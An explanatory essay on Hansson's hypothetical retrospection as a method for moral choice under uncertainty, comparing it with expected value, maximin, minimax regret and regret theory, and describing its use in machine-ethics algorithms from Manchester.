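# Hypothetical retrospection as a way for people and machines to choose under uncertainty

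## What does it mean to choose well when the outcome is unknown?

Hypothetical retrospection is a procedure for judging a choice whose outcome the agent cannot foresee. The agent imagines looking back from each of the different ways things could turn out, and asks whether she could still defend the choice given what she knew when she made it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson set out the procedure in 2007, drawing many of his examples from the management of accidents and other hazards. Since 2023 a group led from the University of Manchester has turned it into algorithms for artificial agents. Both address an old problem in moral philosophy. People have to act before they know what their actions will do, so judging an action takes more than looking at what happened next.

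### Decisions and results

A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up a job he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the man dies.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students this case and a version in which the operation succeeds. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had reasoned from the same facts in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only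 one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said that the outcome should not count.

Those participants were right about the principle. The odds were 92 to 8 in favour of a longer life with less pain, and the physician could not have known beforehand which group this patient would fall into. A bad decision can also turn out well. In an example from Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), someone decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport, despite a 50% risk that it will collapse, and the bridge holds. Anyone who judged decisions only by their results would have to call this one correct.

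Baron and Hershey point out that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as evidence of bad judgement, which is one reason governments hold inquiries after space-shuttle accidents. But once that person has all the information the decision-maker had, the outcome gives no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

Philosophers make the same distinction by separating senses of the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens its discussion with the standard example, which comes from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she does not know which. In an objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug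 is the cure. She cannot follow that advice, and we would blame her for gambling on B or C even if she happened to pick the right one. Given what she knows, she ought to prescribe drug A, even though it is the only option she can be sure is not the best.

"What she knows" can mean what Jill believes or what her evidence supports, and these differ if she has been careless. Hansson's standard is what the agent was justified in believing at the time. A physician who had neglected to read the literature could not defend herself on the grounds that she sincerely thought drug B was safe.

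### Two kinds of uncertainty

Jill faces *outcome uncertainty*, which means she does not know what will happen if she chooses a given option. *Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which moral theory or principle is correct. Suppose someone can save five people by killing one, and she knows exactly who will live and who will die. She may still be torn between a theory that requires saving as many people as possible and one that forbids killing the innocent. More information about the drugs would end Jill's difficulty, but more information about the consequences would not help this person because she already knows them.

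Hansson built his procedure for uncertainty about outcomes and takes the agent's moral values as given. The Manchester algorithms also account for moral uncertainty by applying several moral theories to the same choice.

Decision theorists, who study how to get the most valuable outcome given one's values, use two everyday words in a technical sense. A decision is made under *risk* when the agent knows the relevant probabilities, and under *uncertainty* when she doesn't know them or knows them only in part, such as when she knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. The bypass operation, with its 8% death rate, is a decision under risk, while a newly invented operation would be a decision under uncertainty. Hansson follows this usage, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he warns against relying on it too heavily. Only textbook devices such as fair dice and coins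 come with known probabilities. In almost every real case the probability is an estimate that could be wrong, so treating the decision as one under risk is a simplification, though often a sensible one if we remember that we have made it.

### Moral theories and expected value

Discussions of the subject often draw on three families of moral theory. *Utilitarians* hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected, usually measured in well-being. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of *consequentialism*, the wider view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. *Deontologists* hold that people have duties, such as not to kill, steal or lie, which can forbid an act even when it would do more good than harm. A strict deontologist would not kill one person even to prevent several other killings. *Virtue ethicists* focus on what a person of good character,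 someone honest, just and kind, would do.

Of these, utilitarianism adapts most readily to an unknown outcome, because it already attaches a value to each outcome and the agent can take an average. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option A whose possible outcomes have values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

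EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

An agent who maximises expected value chooses the option for which this sum is highest. For the man with the heart condition, suppose that the only thing of value is years of life from the age of 55, and that a life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation. Then:

Operate: 0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × 0 = 13.8 years
Do not operate: 1 × 10 = 10 years

The physician's choice scores higher even without counting the relief from pain. The method also gives the natural answer for Jill, drug A. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the calculation, a complete cure has a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and the patient's death −100. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for drug A.

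Economists and decision theorists usually call the numbers *utilities* and the average *expected utility*. The change of name can matter because a utility need not measure how good an outcome is. On the orthodox reading, it is a number inferred from an agent's choices. If those choices among uncertain options meet certain consistency conditions, they provably maximise expected utility under some assignment of utilities. So a person can accept the formula without being a utilitarian.

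### What drops out between ethics and decision theory

Moral philosophers have mostly studied cases in which the outcome of each choice is known. In the trolley problem, for example, diverting the trolley will certainly kill one person and leaving it on course will certainly kill five. Philosophers have tended to assume that once ethics has settled such cases, decision theorists can supply the probabilities and work out the rest. Erman (2018), introducing a collection of articles on moral theory and risk, calls this assumption the "division-of-labour premise" and notes that work in moral theory that deals with risk is still rare.

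Hansson starts from the claim that the division of labour leaves something out. Suppose two people are on top of a high building. One throws a brick at a person below, and the other throws a brick without checking whether anybody is there. Both may do wrong, but they do different wrongs, and it is hard to see how a probability could express the difference. Now suppose the careless thrower's brick lands on empty pavement and nobody is hurt. Taken alone, that outcome is the same as if he had checked. If he did something wrong, the wrong was exposing people to danger. That wrong appears in no single outcome, so a theorist who evaluates the outcomes one by one and then averages them will miss it.

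A decision theorist can reply by describing the outcomes more fully, for example by adding "and he had not looked" to the description of the harmless outcome and assigning it a lower value. Hansson accepts that this captures a good deal, including people's intentions and any rights they have infringed. He denies that it captures risk-taking as such, because how risky an act was depends on all the things that could have happened and how likely they were. Orthodox expected utility theory does not allow the utility of an outcome to depend on its probability or on what else was possible, but a deontologist who thinks that a reckless act wrongs the person it endangers, even when no harm follows, wants it to depend on both.

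How serious the gap is depends on whether one shares that thought. A utilitarian who thinks recklessness is wrong only because it makes harm more likely will not see a gap. Most people do seem to see one, though, and many countries punish dangerous driving whether or not the driver hits anyone.

### How small a chance of breaking a duty?

Uncertainty is a harder problem for deontologists, who believe in duties, than for utilitarians, even though avoiding recklessness looks like a matter of duty. Seth Lazar observes in *Duty and Doubt* that consequentialism combines easily with decision theory, while deontologists have offered no systematic account of how to decide under doubt. Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974 in terms of rights. If harming a person violates his rights, he asked, how small a chance of harming him also violates them?

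Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes absolute duties as in danger of becoming either irrelevant to decisions or absurdly demanding. A duty that rules out only acts certain to breach it would hardly ever apply, because very few acts are certain to do so. If the duty instead rules out any act with any chance of breaching it, then nobody may drive a friend to the airport, because every car journey carries some small risk of killing a pedestrian.

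A natural compromise is to permit an act if the probability that it kills an innocent person is below some threshold, say 0.1%, but it is hard to justify that number over 0.2% or 0.01%. Nozick thought a threshold fit poorly with the tradition it was meant to rescue. In that tradition even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum amount of harm, and it would be odd to have a minimum probability. The limit could instead rise with the benefits of the act, which is roughly how people think about driving, but a deontologist who accepts this may end up weighing harms against benefits much as a utilitarian does.

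Thresholds also give inconsistent results when risks add up. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill and forbidden if he is merely oblivious. Suppose the agent may shoot only if the risk of killing an oblivious skier is below 10%, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being oblivious. Each shot is then permitted. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is oblivious is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden.

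Defenders of thresholds have answered that each shot should be judged separately. That works for two shots, but if the marksman has only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it, the same deaths become forbidden. Others apply the limit separately to each person at risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version implies that one should expose a large crowd to risks just under the limit, even if that makes it certain that somebody is seriously harmed, rather than expose one person to a risk just over it.

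A more promising approach is to express duties as utilities after all. Suppose that killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, and that the utility of saving any number of lives never exceeds 100. Then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, as the absolutist wanted, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of killing of up to 10%. This avoids the absurd ban on driving. However, the 10% limit follows directly from the choice of 1,000 and 100, and those numbers still need to be justified. Tenenbaum rejects this approach in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. He argues that an agent who cannot know whether an act is in her power has different actions open to her, so her situation is not a probability-weighted version of one in which she knows.

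Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that also benefits the person exposed to it. For example, others may endanger her by driving because she may drive too. This shifts the focus from how probable the harm is to who bears the risk and who gains from it, though someone still has to judge when a system is fair.

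### The same gap in machines

Machine ethics is the attempt to build artificial agents that take moral considerations into account when they act. Some designers train a system on examples of human decisions. Others work from the top down, writing principles from moral philosophy into the rules by which the system selects an action. These top-down designers face a problem when outcomes are uncertain. A rule against deceiving people is easy to apply to an action that will deceive someone, but it doesn't settle whether the program may take an action with a 3% chance of deceiving someone. A person can use judgement in such a case, but a programmer has to specify how the program will decide.

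*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), by Kolker, Dennis and colleagues at Manchester, cites an exhaustive survey of machine ethics systems built up to 2020, which found that they rarely dealt with the effect of uncertainty. Designers who did use probabilities mostly had the system maximise expected utility, a convenient formula that rests on a contested moral position. The Manchester group attributed the neglect of uncertainty largely to philosophers having given programmers so little to implement. They wanted a way of handling probability that would work with duties as well as utilities, because philosophers have not agreed on which moral theory is correct and the group did not think it was their place to choose one for a machine. Hansson's procedure appealed to them because it favours no particular theory.

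## How does hypothetical retrospection work?

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, starts from an everyday argument. Someone who tells a friend to stop drinking because he will regret it in the morning is asking him to look at tonight from tomorrow's point of view. Hansson calls this the *foresight argument*, and it works because a hangover is easy to predict. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent looks back from several possible futures and tries to find a choice that she could defend in all of them.

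The procedure has four steps:

1. List the options.
2. For each option, work out how things might go after choosing it, and pick the points in time from which to look back.
3. From each of those points, judge whether it was morally acceptable to choose that option rather than one of the others.
4. Choose an option that is acceptable from every point. If there isn't one, choose the option that comes closest.

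A *branch* is a possible course of events, and a *viewpoint* is a point on a branch from which the agent judges her choice. She judges an option only from branches that could follow it, so she does not judge buying a fire alarm from a future in which she never bought one.

In step 4, Hansson requires the agent to choose a permissible option, but not necessarily the best one. If three options are acceptable from every viewpoint, the agent may choose any of them. Someone who maximises expected value has that freedom only when options tie for the highest expected value.

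### Judging a choice from the future

Most of the difficulty lies in step 3, where Hansson allows the agent to use only the information she has when she chooses. Suppose Jill, the physician choosing between three drugs, looks back from a future in which drug B has turned out to be the cure. She could not have known this when she wrote the prescription, so the right choice is still drug A. She imagines the future to take each possibility seriously, but she must still treat the outcome as uncertain. This also makes the procedure different from trying to avoid regret, since people often regret decisions that were right given the information they had.

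When the agent imagines looking back on her decision, she must judge it by the moral values she holds now. Suppose a young doctor expects that thirty years in an expensive private clinic will leave her indifferent to patients who cannot pay. At sixty, she would easily defend a decision to turn them away. Hansson argues that she has no reason to apply values she expects to acquire but does not endorse, so she should imagine her older self judging by her present values. He thinks she can reasonably consider expected changes in taste, such as a later preference for a quiet village when she is buying a house. He concedes that the line between moral values and personal preferences is not always clear. If the agent would be dead or incapable at the imagined future time, she can imagine someone else with her moral standards judging the decision.

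This restriction is less obviously right when the agent expects her values to improve. A person who thinks that working in a hospital will teach her about suffering may want to defer to the views she will have afterwards. But her present values already give her a reason to put some weight on those views, and Hansson's rule lets her act on it.

Her judgement should cover the whole branch, from the decision up to the viewpoint, not just the end state. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking and returns it, washed and with a full tank, before the neighbour notices. The end state is slightly better than if he had left the car alone, but most people would say he wronged his neighbour by taking it. Kolker and colleagues stress that a branch's description can include who acted and with what intentions, so both deontologists and utilitarians can use the procedure.

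The agent does not know in advance which branch she will end up in, so in judging her choice from any one branch, she may cite what could have happened in the others. A woman who bought travel insurance and had an uneventful holiday can defend the purchase by pointing out that she might have broken her leg. Other branches can also count against a choice. The man who threw a brick off a building without looking may imagine a branch in which it lands on empty pavement, but even there he has to answer for the branches in which somebody was standing below. An agent who follows this procedure can therefore recognise that he did wrong even though nobody was hurt.

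Finally, she judges an option against its alternatives. Kolker and colleagues describe choosing A when B was available as choosing A-instead-of-B. This affects which complaints are reasonable. A person who objects to the danger from other people's cars has to compare it with a realistic alternative, which would ban her own car too. If she doesn't own a car, Hansson suggests, she may have to accept the traffic in exchange for something else, such as being allowed to heat her house with a smoky wood stove.

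### Which futures to look back from

Any choice has far more branches than a person could examine, so Hansson's rule is to examine each option in the circumstances where it would be hardest to defend. He calls this approach "refutationist" because the agent tries to refute each option. If she can defend an option in those circumstances, she can defend it in the others, so she need not examine them.

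The branch with the worst outcome is not always the hardest to defend. A meteorite could do more damage to a factory than a fire, but nobody would blame the owner for failing to prepare for one. If three people die in a small fire because he locked the emergency exit to prevent theft, his decision is much harder to defend.

The agent's own later decisions can create branches too. Kolker and colleagues report that Hansson sees no reason to leave these out, given how poorly people control what they will do in future. A man who starts smoking, intending to stop after a year, should look back from a future in which he did not stop.

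The search rule also tends to limit how far ahead she has to look. The further ahead she looks, the less she can tell what difference her choice will have made, and the less the branches following one option will differ in value from those following another. The point from which her choice is hardest to defend is therefore usually fairly close to the decision. Hansson claims this only for typical cases, and there are clear exceptions. Someone deciding where to bury nuclear waste may find her choice hardest to defend from a point thousands of years away, when the containers have leaked and nobody remembers where they are.

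*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) applies hypothetical retrospection to effects that are very hard to foresee. It is the last of five steps for assessing arguments that rest on the mere possibility that a technology will have some effect. In an earlier step, the assessor considers whether the effect might be unlimited in space and time, so Hansson evidently does not think that distant consequences can always be left out of the assessment.

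Viewpoints should also be equally informative, as far as possible. Hansson's example is a choice between 10,000 euros in one month and a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning 30,000 euros in a year's time and otherwise pays nothing. If the agent looks back after a month, she knows exactly what taking the money brought her, but all she knows about the ticket is that she still has it. Looking back then leaves out the branch in which the ticket loses, where choosing it is hardest to defend. Hansson compares this to judging two opera performances from a sound recording of one and a silent film of the other.

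A woman can choose between a certain 10,000 euros and an even chance of 30,000 euros or nothing. In hypothetical retrospection, she imagines looking back on each possible outcome a year later. In the case where she gambled and got nothing, she can ask whether the chance of 30,000 euros was worth giving up a certain 10,000. The answer may well depend on whether she needed the money for rent.

### The factory owner's choice

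Hansson's main example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that he will use only temporarily. Sprinklers would protect the building better but cost much more. Hansson gives no figures, so the following numbers are invented. Twenty people will work in the building for two years, and the chance of a fire in that time is 2%. The alarm costs 60,000 euros and the sprinklers 800,000. The owner has 900,000 euros to spend on safety. The old presses in his main factory crush a worker's hand about once a year, and he had planned to spend 800,000 of that money on replacing them. He can afford both the alarm and new presses, but if he buys the sprinklers he has to keep the old presses.

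He can leave the building unprotected, install the alarm, or install the sprinklers. After each choice there may or may not be a fire, which gives six branches. He places every viewpoint on the day he gives up the building, because by then he will know in each branch whether there was a fire.

Leaving the building unprotected is hardest to defend if there is a fire. Several people are dead, and an alarm would have got them out. He can say that the chance of a fire was only 2%, but that is a poor excuse when he could have bought the alarm and still replaced the presses. The choice is unacceptable from this viewpoint, so he can rule it out.

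The sprinklers are hardest to defend if there is no fire, because they have never gone off and two people in the main factory have crushed hands. The owner can reply that the sprinklers would have been useful if there had been a fire. But everyone would have got out of that fire with an alarm, and the sprinklers would only have saved a building he was about to give up, so he rules them out as well.

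That leaves the alarm, which someone could criticize whether or not there is a fire. If there is no fire, he has spent 60,000 euros on an alarm that never rang. He can answer, as Hansson's owner does, that he had to consider the branch in which it would have saved lives. If there is a fire, everyone escapes but the building burns down, and he may well regret not having bought sprinklers. He can still say he made the right decision, because a future without a fire was much more probable, and in that future buying sprinklers would have meant going without the new presses. The alarm is acceptable from both viewpoints, so he should install it.

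### When no option passes

Hansson doubts that such an option always exists. After a serious accident, people nearly always find something they should have done differently. Preventing every such accident might take precautions so expensive that nobody could justify them in the far more likely branches where nothing goes wrong. He treats these cases as moral dilemmas. The term usually means a situation in which no option is acceptable, and he extends it to situations in which every option is unacceptable in at least one branch. The agent can still choose an option that is no worse than any other.

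He makes this precise in a footnote. Let A be the set of options and V the set of viewpoints, and let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. A value of 0 means that there is no violation. The agent faces a dilemma if every option has a value above 0 from at least one viewpoint. She then finds the highest value that each option reaches from any viewpoint and chooses the option for which this is lowest:

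choose the a in A that minimises max f(a, v), taken over all v in V

The formula also covers cases where an option is acceptable from every viewpoint. Such an option has a maximum of 0, and no option can do better.

Suppose the top floor of the temporary building has only one narrow staircase, and the two people who work there would die in a fire even if the alarm went off. Sprinklers would save them. The owner might then score his options from 0 to 10 as follows (these numbers are also invented):

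| Option | f if there is no fire | f if there is a fire | Highest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sprinklers | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Leaving the building unprotected scores 3 even without a fire, because he exposed twenty people to a danger he could cheaply have reduced. The alarm is no longer faultless, since two people die if there is a fire. But their deaths were very unlikely when he chose, while the injuries from the old presses were close to certain, so he considers the sprinklers harder to defend. The alarm has the lowest maximum score, so he should choose it.

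This resembles *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but the two give different answers here. The worst outcome is two deaths with the alarm and two crushed hands with the sprinklers, so an owner who followed maximin would buy the sprinklers. He would do so whether the chance of a fire was 2% or one in a million, because maximin doesn't use probability. Hansson's owner considers probability when he sets the values of f. If faulty wiring raised the chance of a fire to 40%, he could hardly plead that the two deaths were unlikely. The alarm's score in the branch with a fire might rise from 4 to 8, and the sprinklers' score in the branch without one might fall from 6 to 2. He should then choose the sprinklers, although the possible outcomes are the same as before.

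Kolker and colleagues, whose source is Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), describe the fallback differently. They say that if no option is acceptable in all its branches, the agent should maximise acceptability in the most probable ones. They also use probability in the search rule, so the agent looks for the most probable of the developments that are hard to defend.

The two fallbacks can conflict. Suppose one option has a 98% chance of turning out faultless and a 2% chance of turning out gravely wrong, with an f of 9, while another is slightly wrong in every branch, with an f of 1. Under the 2007 rule, the agent should choose the second option, but if she maximises the probability of ending up in an acceptable branch, she should choose the first.

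Kolker and colleagues may have paraphrased Hansson loosely, since they give no quotation or page number for their version and do not cite his 2007 article. This is therefore not good evidence that he changed his mind between 2007 and 2013. The difference carries over into machines. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the fallback is to pick the action with the lowest probability of *negative retrospection*, which means looking back from an imagined outcome and judging that the choice was wrong given what the agent knew.

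### A framework for argument

Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection a framework for argumentation, not a complete moral theory, and explains the difference through the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it, a situation he called the *original position*. He argued that they would choose two principles of justice. Rawls said that a reader could accept one part of his theory without the other. Someone might think that the original position is a good way to reason about justice and still believe that Rawls drew the wrong conclusions from it.

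Hypothetical retrospection is a way of thinking about a problem, like Rawls's original position, while expected utility maximisation is a criterion for ranking the answers, like his two principles of justice. The two are therefore not straightforward rivals, and a person could reason in Hansson's way and use expected utilities as part of her argument.

Hansson also points out two ways in which his framework differs from Rawls's. People use the original position to derive general rules, which they then apply to real cases, whereas a factory owner applies hypothetical retrospection directly to the question of what to install. The fire the owner imagines might also actually happen, while nobody will ever be in the original position. Hansson thinks people's moral intuitions are more useful when they respond to a realistic situation described in full, including who exposed whom to the risk and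 who benefited.

The comparison makes hypothetical retrospection seem more definite than it is. Rawls specified what the people in the original position know and want in enough detail to argue that they would reach a definite result, but Hansson leaves the moral values to the agent. Two conscientious owners could agree on every fact about the building, follow all four steps and still install different systems, because one cares more about avoiding deaths and the other about preventing injuries that are nearly certain.

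### What determines f?

The main objection to the procedure is that it depends entirely on f, and Hansson does not say how to calculate f. He admits that the formula is "somewhat overexact". To program the procedure, Kolker and colleagues had to supply their own steps for comparing branches because they found none in his account.

The formula alone rules out very little, because any method that gives each option an overall score can be made to fit it. For the man with the heart condition, the operation had an expected value of 13.8 years of life and doing nothing had 10. A physician could define f as the amount by which an option falls short of the highest expected value available, and use the same figure from every viewpoint. The operation would then have an f of 0 and doing nothing an f of 3.8. By minimising the maximum of f, she would always choose the option with the highest expected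 value. A deontologist could do something similar with the probability of breaking a duty.

Hansson's restrictions on step 3 exclude more. For example, he does not let an agent turn the formula into maximin by having f measure only how bad the outcome is, because she would then be ignoring what she knew about the probabilities when she chose.

It also helps that f need not be very precise. The agent chooses by comparing values of f, so only their order matters, and squaring every number in the owner's table would not change his decision. He needs to know only which of two violations is worse, whereas calculating expected values would also require knowing how much worse. Even so, he must rank violations of different kinds, such as letting two people die in an unlikely fire and letting two others lose the use of a hand. People disagree about such comparisons, and the procedure gives them no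 way to settle the disagreement.

Hansson gives some guidance on which arguments should affect f. If a branch is likely, that counts in favour of a precaution that would help in it, and if it is unlikely, that counts against the precaution, even if nobody can put a number on the probability. He also proposes that uncertainty usually gives the agent more moral freedom, a principle he calls *uncertainty transduction*. For example, a man buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday should choose the play she would prefer, if he knows which one that is. If he has very little idea, he may choose the one he would like to see himself. Similarly, suppose the best estimates give one drug an 80% chance of curing a patient and another 70%. A physician who has good reason to trust those figures is probably obliged to prescribe the first drug, but if the estimates are unreliable, she has more freedom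 to choose.

When the risk falls on other people, Hansson relies on a fair exchange of risks and benefits. He prefers this to a test that some lawyers use in negligence cases, which is whether an average person would take the precaution if that person bore all the costs and received all the benefits. He finds that test too permissive because some people are more cautious than average, and the fact that most people would accept a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it on the rest.

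These considerations are useful, but they don't define f, and they leave most of the weighing to the agent. The weighing is simplest when one person's loss doesn't have to be set against another's gain. In *Reflecting on the Future*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson (2013) considers only problems of this kind, such as risks that affect only the person who takes them and risks that a group shares equally. He leaves conflicts between people to later chapters. The factory owner's problem is harder because he has to weigh the people in one building against those in another.

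Another, less obvious difficulty with f is that it is unclear why the agent's judgement of an option should ever differ between viewpoints. From each one, she uses the same information and values, and she may appeal to all the other branches. A perfectly consistent owner would judge the alarm the same way whether he imagined a fire or a quiet two years, so there would be no point in looking for the highest value of f. But Hansson needs the judgements to differ, because in his dilemmas an option is acceptable in some branches and unacceptable in others.

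He explains that an accident gives people a reason to reconsider their earlier conduct, and in particular whether they were justified in thinking the accident so improbable. That is true of real accidents, but an imaginary one is no evidence about how often accidents happen. Imagining one can still draw the owner's attention to reasons he already had, such as an unanswered letter from the fire inspector. On this reading, each value of f is a fallible estimate of how wrong the choice is, and the agent uses the highest because people tend to overlook their own negligence. This guards against complacency but not against the opposite error, which the students made when they thought less of a physician's reasoning after hearing that the patient had died.

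## Is it the same as trying to avoid regret?

Hansson uses an example to distinguish hypothetical retrospection from regret avoidance. In it, you decline a chance to put your savings into a high-risk company, and six months later the company has boomed and its shareholders are rich. You may well regret declining, but given what you knew at the time, you did the right thing. Trying only to avoid regret would have given you little help in deciding, because the company might have failed, and then you would have regretted investing.

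Hansson draws on a distinction that the philosopher Michael Weber made in 1998. *Outcome regret* is about how things turned out. *Decision-making regret* requires the person to think, in hindsight, that she had a reason available at the time to choose differently. Your regret about the company is outcome regret. If you had declined because you confused it with a similarly named company, and a minute's checking would have cleared this up, you could also regret the decision. In hypothetical retrospection, the agent is supposed to imagine only decision-making regret.

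Weber's definition is a little too broad for this purpose, because nearly every rejected option has something in its favour. You did have a reason to invest, namely the chance of getting rich. Hansson's test is whether the choice was wrong given everything the agent knew. The agent therefore can't use regret as a shortcut, because she has to work out whether the choice was wrong before she can say whether she would regret it in the relevant sense.

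### Minimising the largest regret

Decision theorists often treat regret as a number instead of a feeling. The usual measure, according to Wikipedia's *Regret (decision theory)* (2008), is the difference in value between the decision someone made and the best decision she could have made. An agent who follows the *minimax regret* rule finds the largest regret each option could bring and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

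Suppose a shop sells a 10-euro warranty on an appliance that would cost 100 euros to replace, and the probability that the appliance fails is 0.001.

| Option | Cost if it works | Cost if it fails | Regret if it works | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the warranty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Do not buy it | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

If the appliance fails, a customer without a warranty has paid 100 euros when she could have paid 10, so her regret is 90. The largest regret from buying is only 10, so the rule tells her to buy. On average, however, the warranty saves her only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 euros, a hundredth of its price. The rule takes no account of probability, and she would have to buy even if the chance of failure were one in a million. She would stop only when the price reached 50 euros, where the two largest regrets are equal. (With maximin, she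 would go on buying until the price reached 100.)

In hypothetical retrospection, she imagines that the appliance has failed and she has no warranty. She is annoyed and 100 euros poorer. But she can say that failure was very unlikely and that the shop was charging a hundred times what the cover was worth. If she could afford the loss, declining the warranty was acceptable. Declining is also acceptable if the appliance works.

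Buying the warranty is harder to defend. If the appliance works, she can point out that it might have failed, just as the factory owner points out that there might have been a fire. But his alarm protected twenty people's lives, while her warranty protected her from a loss she could easily afford. Still, wasting 10 euros of her own money hardly violates a moral requirement, so Hansson could allow her either to buy the warranty or to decline it. If she were spending the savings of a child in her care, the purchase would be harder to justify.

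If the customer used the regrets in the table as her values of f, Hansson's fallback rule for dilemmas would become minimax regret. He rules this out, as he does maximin, because f has to reflect the probabilities.

### Regret theory

In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed *regret theory*, which combines regret with probability. David Bell and Peter Fishburn published very similar theories the same year. Sugden (2015) says in *The history of 'Regret Theory'* that they all worked independently.

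Loomes and Sugden suppose that how much someone enjoys an outcome depends partly on what she would have got from the option she rejected. Suppose she chooses between options A and B, and the world may turn out in n ways with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. In the i-th of these, A would give her something of value aᵢ and B something of value bᵢ. When B is the alternative, A is worth

Σ pᵢ [aᵢ + R(aᵢ − bᵢ)]

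The function R is negative when B would have been better, which represents regret, and positive when B would have been worse, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. If she subtracts the corresponding sum for B, she finds that she should choose A when

Σ pᵢ Q(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 0, where Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x)

Without the R terms, this is ordinary expected utility. Loomes and Sugden assume that Q grows faster than the difference x, so one large regret counts for more than two regrets half its size.

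Regret theory was developed to explain why people's choices depart from expected utility theory. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng list the *common ratio effect* among the experimental findings that led researchers to look for alternatives. Most people prefer 3,000 euros for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But most also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the larger prize both times or the smaller prize both times.

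Regret theory allows the switch. Measure money in thousands of euros, and let Q(x) be x² for gains and −x² for losses. In the first choice, the certain sum turns out better by 3 with probability 0.2 and worse by 1 with probability 0.8:

0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1

This is positive, so she takes the certain sum. In the second choice, suppose there is a separate draw for each ticket. The chance that only the 3,000-euro ticket wins is 0.20, the chance that only the 4,000-euro ticket wins is 0.15, and the chance that both win is 0.05. For the smaller prize, the sum is

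0.20 × 9 − 0.15 × 16 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.65

This is negative, so she now goes for the larger prize. In the first choice, the regret of giving up a certain 3,000 and getting nothing outweighs any other. In the second, she could easily end up with nothing either way, and missing out on 4,000 would hurt more than missing out on 3,000.

Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggests that expected utility theory appears to fail only because economists describe outcomes in terms of money alone. Someone who also dislikes finding out that another option would have been better may be willing to pay to avoid this. That seems reasonable. If the woman in the shop knows that she would lie awake for weeks over a lost 100 euros, she can count the lost sleep as a foreseeable harm in hypothetical retrospection too. But it counts in the same way as a headache would, and it doesn't show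 that declining the warranty was wrong.

With the same function Q, regret theory implies that she should not buy the warranty, because 0.001 × 90² − 0.999 × 10² is about −92. She would buy it if the chance of failure were above about 1.2%, whereas someone minimising expected costs would buy it only if the chance were above 10%.

Regret theory can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose a wheel is equally likely to stop on red, green or blue, and three tickets pay as follows in euros:

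| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| B | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Ticket A pays 100 less than B on two colours and 200 more on the third. The one large difference outweighs the two small ones, so she prefers A to B. For the same reason she prefers B to C, and C to A. If she would pay a euro for each swap, it seems a dealer could take all her money. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to choices among more than two options and show that such a person need not go bankrupt.

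Hypothetical retrospection gives her no reason to swap. Every ticket has the same chance of paying 100, 200 or 300 euros, and she could not have predicted the colour, so she can defend her choice whichever ticket she holds.

### Never having to blame oneself

The moral philosopher John Rawls came closer to Hansson's idea than the decision theorists did. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) says that a rational individual should always act so that "he need never blame himself", however his plans work out. Such a person may still regret following a plan that seemed best at the time, Rawls says, but will not think that his choice was open to criticism.

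Rawls adds that any risks the person takes must be worthwhile, so that he can still defend his choice if the worst he had reason to foresee happens. This is very close to Hansson's rule of looking back from wherever an option is hardest to defend. But Rawls is writing about a person's own good and what he owes to his later self, while Hansson is mainly concerned with what people owe to others, such as the workers who would be in the building if it caught fire.

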